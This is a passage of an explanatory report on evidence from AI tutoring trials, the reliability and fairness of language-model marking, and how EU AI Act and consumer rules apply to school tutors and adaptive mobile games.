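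*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares this trial with another by the same researcher, which gave tentative evidence that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling middle-school pupils.

### Marking written answers

A chatbot has to judge what a student wrote to choose a good hint, and some of these systems also use that judgement for other purposes. Medly marks long written answers against exam boards' criteria. In Taipei, a language model's rating of a student's questions affected the difficulty of the next problem. That program could mistake a student who writes short, blunt questions in a second language for one who is just trying to get the answer, and so underestimate the student's ability.

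Researchers usually check a model's marking by comparing it with a human's, but a high rate of agreement can mean little when one label is much more common than the others. Contractor and Reyes had a research assistant and a language model label the same ChatGPT conversations. The two agreed 87% of the time on whether AI had done work for the student, and 82% of the time on whether it had worked with the student. By the assistant's count, the second label applied to 88% of users. A model that attached it to 88% of conversations at random would agree with the assistant 79% of the time, so 82% is hardly better than chance. The first label applied to 36%, which makes chance agreement only 54%, so 87% is a good result. Similarly, if a teacher gives two-thirds of essays a B, a program that gives every essay a B will agree with the teacher two-thirds of the time.

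Good overall agreement can hide unfairness to one group, as the *CriticaLLM* judge's different rulings for male and female characters suggest. A school could check for this the way a game's developers could, by changing only the name on an essay or the dialect it is written in. It would also have to submit the unchanged essay repeatedly, because a model's marks, like its rulings in a game, may vary at random. If the marks for one essay have a standard deviation of 2 points, two markings of it will differ by 3 points or more about 29% of the time, so a 3-point gap between two names would be weak evidence of bias. European Union rules treat grading students as a use of AI that needs special care, and these checks would show whether that care had been taken.

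In the Medly trial, AI marked the final test, and the class teacher then checked and approved each mark. A teacher who has seen a suggested mark may hesitate to change it. The Medly group had also spent four weeks writing answers for a language model to assess, so part of their advantage could come from having learned to satisfy that kind of marker. Some of that skill would help in the real exam, where the same key phrases earn marks, but some might not. In Turkey and Taipei, independent people marked the exams.

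### Praise that tells students nothing

Tutors also judge pupils' work when they praise it. Wang and colleagues count remarks such as "Good job" among the weaker things a tutor can say, because the pupil doesn't find out what was right or have to explain it. Tutors with the suggestion button gave less of this generic praise and asked more probing questions. In the LearnLM trial, about a fifth of the supervisors' edits adjusted the model's tone. One supervisor said that its frequent use of emojis "comes across as a bit fake" and that students noticed.

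Praise is useful to a student only if the tutor praises good work more often than bad work. Suppose a tutor praises 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A student who thinks an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and then hears praise, should raise that estimate to just 51%. A student who assumes that praise means the answer is right will be far too confident, and may stop practising a skill they haven't learned. If the tutor praised only 10% of wrong answers, the student should raise the estimate to 90%.

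None of these trials varied praise by itself, so they can't show how much it distorts students' opinions of their own work. The Turkish students' overconfidence could have come from praise or from finishing more problems than they could have done alone.

### Why practice scores and satisfaction mislead

The Turkish trial shows most clearly why a tutor shouldn't be judged by practice scores alone. The ordinary chatbot put students 14 points ahead in practice but 5 points behind in the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have bought a product that lowered exam scores. The LearnLM trial showed a milder form of this pattern. Students with a human tutor were 26 points more likely than those with a written hint to correct a question they had just got wrong, but under 5 points more likely to succeed on the next topic. Most of the immediate benefit was limited to that one question.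 In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded from the 20 studies available to them that AI improves performance while students have it but has mixed effects once they work alone.

Satisfaction is no better a guide, because students liked the tutors whether or not they learned more from them. At Harvard, 83% said the chatbot's explanations were at least as good as those of the human instructors, and they had learned more. The Turkish students with the safeguarded chatbot also believed they had done better, but they hadn't. Records of use can't show on their own that a tutor improved results. Each extra question a student answered on Medly was associated with 0.18 more marks on the test, but Harrison and colleagues warn that motivation could explain both. The same is true of minutes spent on Duolingo.

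The tutors that helped mostly left the thinking to the student and had something reliable to work from, such as a prepared solution or a human supervisor. Chatbots did harm when students could take answers from them, or when they seem to have replaced other coursework. Withholding answers was not enough to make a tutor effective. In Turkey it prevented a loss but produced no gain, and Khanmigo, which also withheld answers, showed little sign of adding to ordinary practice. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments that steered students towards using AI for explanation or effort, and four of them raised later test scores. In the Turkish case, however, the improvement is measured against the ordinary chatbot, which had lowered scores. The better-supported gains came from changing what students or tutors did next. Students in Taipei got a harder or easier problem, and human tutors in the American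 lessons asked a better question.

Most of the models named in these trials are now old. Harrison and colleagues point out that a product can change so much during a trial that the result applies to a version schools no longer use. A current model would solve nearly all of the Turkish practice problems that GPT-4 got wrong, so it would mislead students less often, but it would also give them much more reliable answers to copy.

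## European Union rules on grading and manipulative design

European Union law treats an adaptive program differently in a school and in a game, even if both use the same formula. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of artificial intelligence, covers tutoring software in schools. A match-three puzzle game comes mainly under consumer law, which deals with what players buy and what the company tells them before they buy it.

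### When a tutor counts as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk. In education, these are programs that:

- decide admissions or assign students to institutions
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assess what level of education someone will receive or can access
- watch for cheating during tests

The second entry nearly describes a mastery tutor, whose estimates decide what a student practises next. The entry also covers a language model that marks essays for a school. The Act's preamble says that such systems can determine the course of a person's education and working life and perpetuate discrimination. The entries concern educational institutions, so a language app used at home for pleasure is probably not high-risk.

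The Act exempts some programs that barely influence a decision, such as one that checks a teacher's finished marks for inconsistencies. Programs that profile people, by automatically evaluating things like their performance or behaviour, can't use this exemption, so an ordinary mastery tutor probably doesn't qualify. But the Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people. A tutor that moves students on after three correct answers in a row may therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties, although that rule can leave slow learners without the skill.

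### What developers and schools must do

The developer of a high-risk tutor must train and test it on data that represent the students it is meant for, and check for biases that could lead to discrimination. These checks could reveal that a program gives lower marks to essays in a particular dialect, but only if the developer has the right records. The Eedi audit, for example, had no family income data for most pupils.

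The program must automatically log what it does, and the school must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If a student complains in May about an estimate from September, the school may already have deleted the record.

The developer must state in the instructions how accurate the program is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The school must also assign a trained person to oversee the program, with the power to override or stop it. This protects students from obvious errors, but overrides don't always improve results, as with the Cognitive Tutor.

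Schools must tell students when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A student can also ask the school to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the student considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, a tutoring program might give a student ten extra exercises on fractions, and the school might later use the program's estimates to put the student in a lower maths group for the year. The student almost certainly couldn't demand an explanation of the extra exercises, but might be able to for the group placement, especially if it limits which exams the student can take.

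### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Euronews (2025) listed the evaluation of school exams among the uses affected.

The EU published the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in its Official Journal on July 24, 2026. It took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment moved the start date for education to December 2, 2027, as the law firm Garrigues explains.

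The Commission argued that the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. That is a reasonable ground for delay, but the delay leaves students without these protections for another 16 months. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so students probably can't use it before December 2027 either. Data protection law already gives them a narrower right to information when a program makes a significant decision entirely by itself.

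### Reading frustration from a webcam

The delay doesn't affect the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, which have applied since February 2, 2025. One of them forbids AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Under the EU's AI Act, a school can't use maths tutoring software that detects frustration in a student's face through a webcam and then offers an easier exercise. The ban applies even though the software is meant to help, and the Act makes no exception for students who consent. According to the preamble, inferences about emotions are unreliable because people show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and such systems are more dangerous in schools and workplaces because of the imbalance of power there.

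The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a person's way of typing. A tutor can still infer frustration from a run of wrong answers or a message reading "I hate this". The ban would therefore not cover the program in Taipei that judged students' effort from their attempts and messages. The distinction has some justification, even though a tutor could make the same guess about a student from a face or a message, because students can choose what to type much more easily than they can control their expressions, and a webcam films them for the whole lesson.

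A game can legally detect the same frustration in a player at home. The guidelines similarly allow a language app to use emotion recognition with people learning on their own, but not with students whose school requires the app. But since August 2026, the game company has had to tell players that it is reading their emotions. From December 2027, emotion recognition will itself also count as high-risk, so the company will have to meet requirements for data, logging and human oversight much like those for a school tutor.

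### How much harm the AI Act requires

How a game uses the player's frustration can also make it illegal. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion, but only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

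The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm. Whether harm is significant depends on factors such as how severe and lasting it is, how vulnerable the person is, and whether small harms add up. If the game gives a frustrated 14-year-old an easier board, significant harm is unlikely. If it waits until the child is most frustrated to offer extra moves for €1, a single purchase is still a small loss. But a child who buys them every day for a year spends €365, and the case for a ban becomes much stronger if the child is also losing sleep.

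The guidelines describe a similar prohibited system, a game that analyses individual children's behaviour and gives them unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play. To apply the ban to a real game, a regulator would have to show that the AI changed players' behaviour. A company's own A/B tests could help show that change, but not necessarily the harm, which the published match-three experiments didn't measure.

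### The consumer rules that apply to games now

Consumer law has a lower threshold than significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It also bans advertising that directly urges children to buy. A separate directive on consumer rights requires sellers to state the full price and disclose whether an automated decision personalised it.

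Neither directive mentions difficulty. A player could argue that a company misleads customers by hiding that it chose an unusually hard board, since anyone deciding whether to pay for extra moves would want to know. The company could reply that boards have always varied by luck, and the player would struggle to prove that the company had chosen this one.

The authorities have concentrated on virtual currencies instead. In March 2025, the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network, a group of national regulators, published principles for games that sell coins or gems. According to The Brussels Times' *EU probes gaming firms as concerns mount over virtual currency practices* (2026), companies should show real prices, avoid pushing players into buying more currency than they need, and let them withdraw from a purchase of unused currency within 14 days.

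The principles are not binding in themselves. On September 30, 2026, the network said that many companies had made no substantive changes and announced coordinated action involving nine of them, including King over *Candy Crush Saga*. It is separately pursuing Activision Blizzard over *Call of Duty Mobile* and *Diablo Immortal*.

According to Mobilegamer.biz's *Video Games Europe hits back at EU watchdog* (2026), the trade bodies Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation reject the network's classification of game currency as a "digital representation of value". They say they have been asking for its legal basis since spring 2025. They offered six commitments if the authorities resolve the legal uncertainty, including clearer prices and refunds for wholly unused bundles within 48 hours of purchase.

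### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. As of December, the proposal is not law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force.

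*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the main changes for games. Companies would not be allowed to sell minors loot boxes, which are paid rewards with random contents, or let them pay to win or progress. Virtual currencies would be off for minors until a parent approved them, and prices in those currencies would have to appear in real money. Players of any age would be able to turn off loot boxes and any feature designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use.

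The rule on compulsive use matters most for difficulty adjustment. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent Commission proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. A regulator could argue that the rule covers a program like Electronic Arts' match-three system, which chose boards to maximise the number of rounds. If that argument succeeded, the company would have to disclose the system, because players can't turn off a feature they don't know about.

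The draft would also make clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as consolidating how lawyers have come to interpret the existing directive. A practice that unfairly keeps someone playing could therefore break the law even if they never buy anything.

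The proposal is weaker on personalisation. It would ban personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm if the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, but it has no specific ban on personalised odds. A company could charge everyone €1 for extra moves and give harder boards to the players most likely to pay. The proposal's general ban on manipulative interfaces might cover this, but a court would have to decide whether a starting board is part of the interface.

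### Consumer groups and the games industry

Consumer groups applauded the proposal, according to Steininger's *DFA* (2026), though it gives them less than some had asked for. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, had called in its March *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a complete ban on premium currencies, paid loot boxes and pay-to-win. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to the campaign network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the draft in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) but objects that it leaves too much responsibility with users. The off switch is open to this criticism, since people who play compulsively may be the least likely to look for it.

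The industry's trade bodies called the proposed restrictions "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" (Mobilegamer.biz, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*, 2026). In Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026), King's president, Todd Green, says companies will struggle to tell whether the act covers ordinary features such as optional purchases. Ilkka Paananen, head of the mobile games company Supercell, says about 95% of its monthly players pay nothing and argues that restricting the few who pay would mean fewer free games for everyone.

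Paananen also says that any euro value for game currency would be a guess, because players buy it at different prices. This argument is less persuasive. If 1,000 gems cost €10 on their own and €7 in a bundle, an item priced at 200 gems costs between €1.40 and €2, and the draft allows companies to show an estimate.

The objection about which games count as aimed at children is stronger. *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) reports that under a leaked draft, an age rating suitable for under-18s could be evidence that a game is aimed at them. Paananen reads the proposal as treating every game rated below 18 this way, which would include many games played mostly by adults. *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) calls the number of games affected the biggest open question for players.

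ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that the Commission confuses addiction with engagement, and that a definition based on "excessive" use could equally cover books and television. The criticism is partly valid for difficulty adjustment, because a rise in rounds played could come from either compulsion or enjoyment. But an off switch needs less evidence than a ban, because contented players can ignore it.

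### What each program must tell a 14-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old uses an adaptive maths tutor at school and plays a match-three game at home. The game sells packs of 500 coins for €5 and charges 90 coins for extra moves. The table shows what the game company must disclose, and what the tutor's developer or the school must disclose.

| Information | Maths tutor | Match-three game |
|---|---|---|
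| What it uses personal data for | Required now | Required now |
| That the program helps make decisions about the student | Required from December 2027 | No equivalent duty |
| Its role in a decision with significant effects | On request, probably from December 2027 | Unlikely to apply |
| The price of extra moves in euros | Not relevant | Expected now by consumer authorities |
| Whether an automated decision personalised a price | Not relevant | Required now |
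| How it sets difficulty | No specific duty | No specific duty |

The school could meet its future duty by saying that a program estimates which maths skills students have learned and that teachers use the estimates to choose groups. It wouldn't have to volunteer the student's estimate, the mastery threshold, or the fact that asking for a hint can lower the estimate. If the school put the student in a lower group, the student might be able to ask how much the program influenced that decision.

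The authorities read current law to mean that the game should show that the extra moves cost €0.90 and shouldn't push the player into buying a €5 pack to get them. If the Digital Fairness Act passes as proposed, coins would be disabled until a parent approved them, and the company might not be able to sell extra moves to a minor at all, because the moves help players progress.

Data protection law comes closest to requiring an explanation of either program's adjustments. For both, the company must state the purposes for which it uses personal data, in language a child can understand. European data protection authorities cite "personalised services" as an example of wording that is too vague. If a game uses play records to choose boards, the company should therefore disclose this in its privacy notice. But few 14-year-olds read privacy notices, and neither current law nor the proposal specifically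 requires the company to tell players when a level begins.
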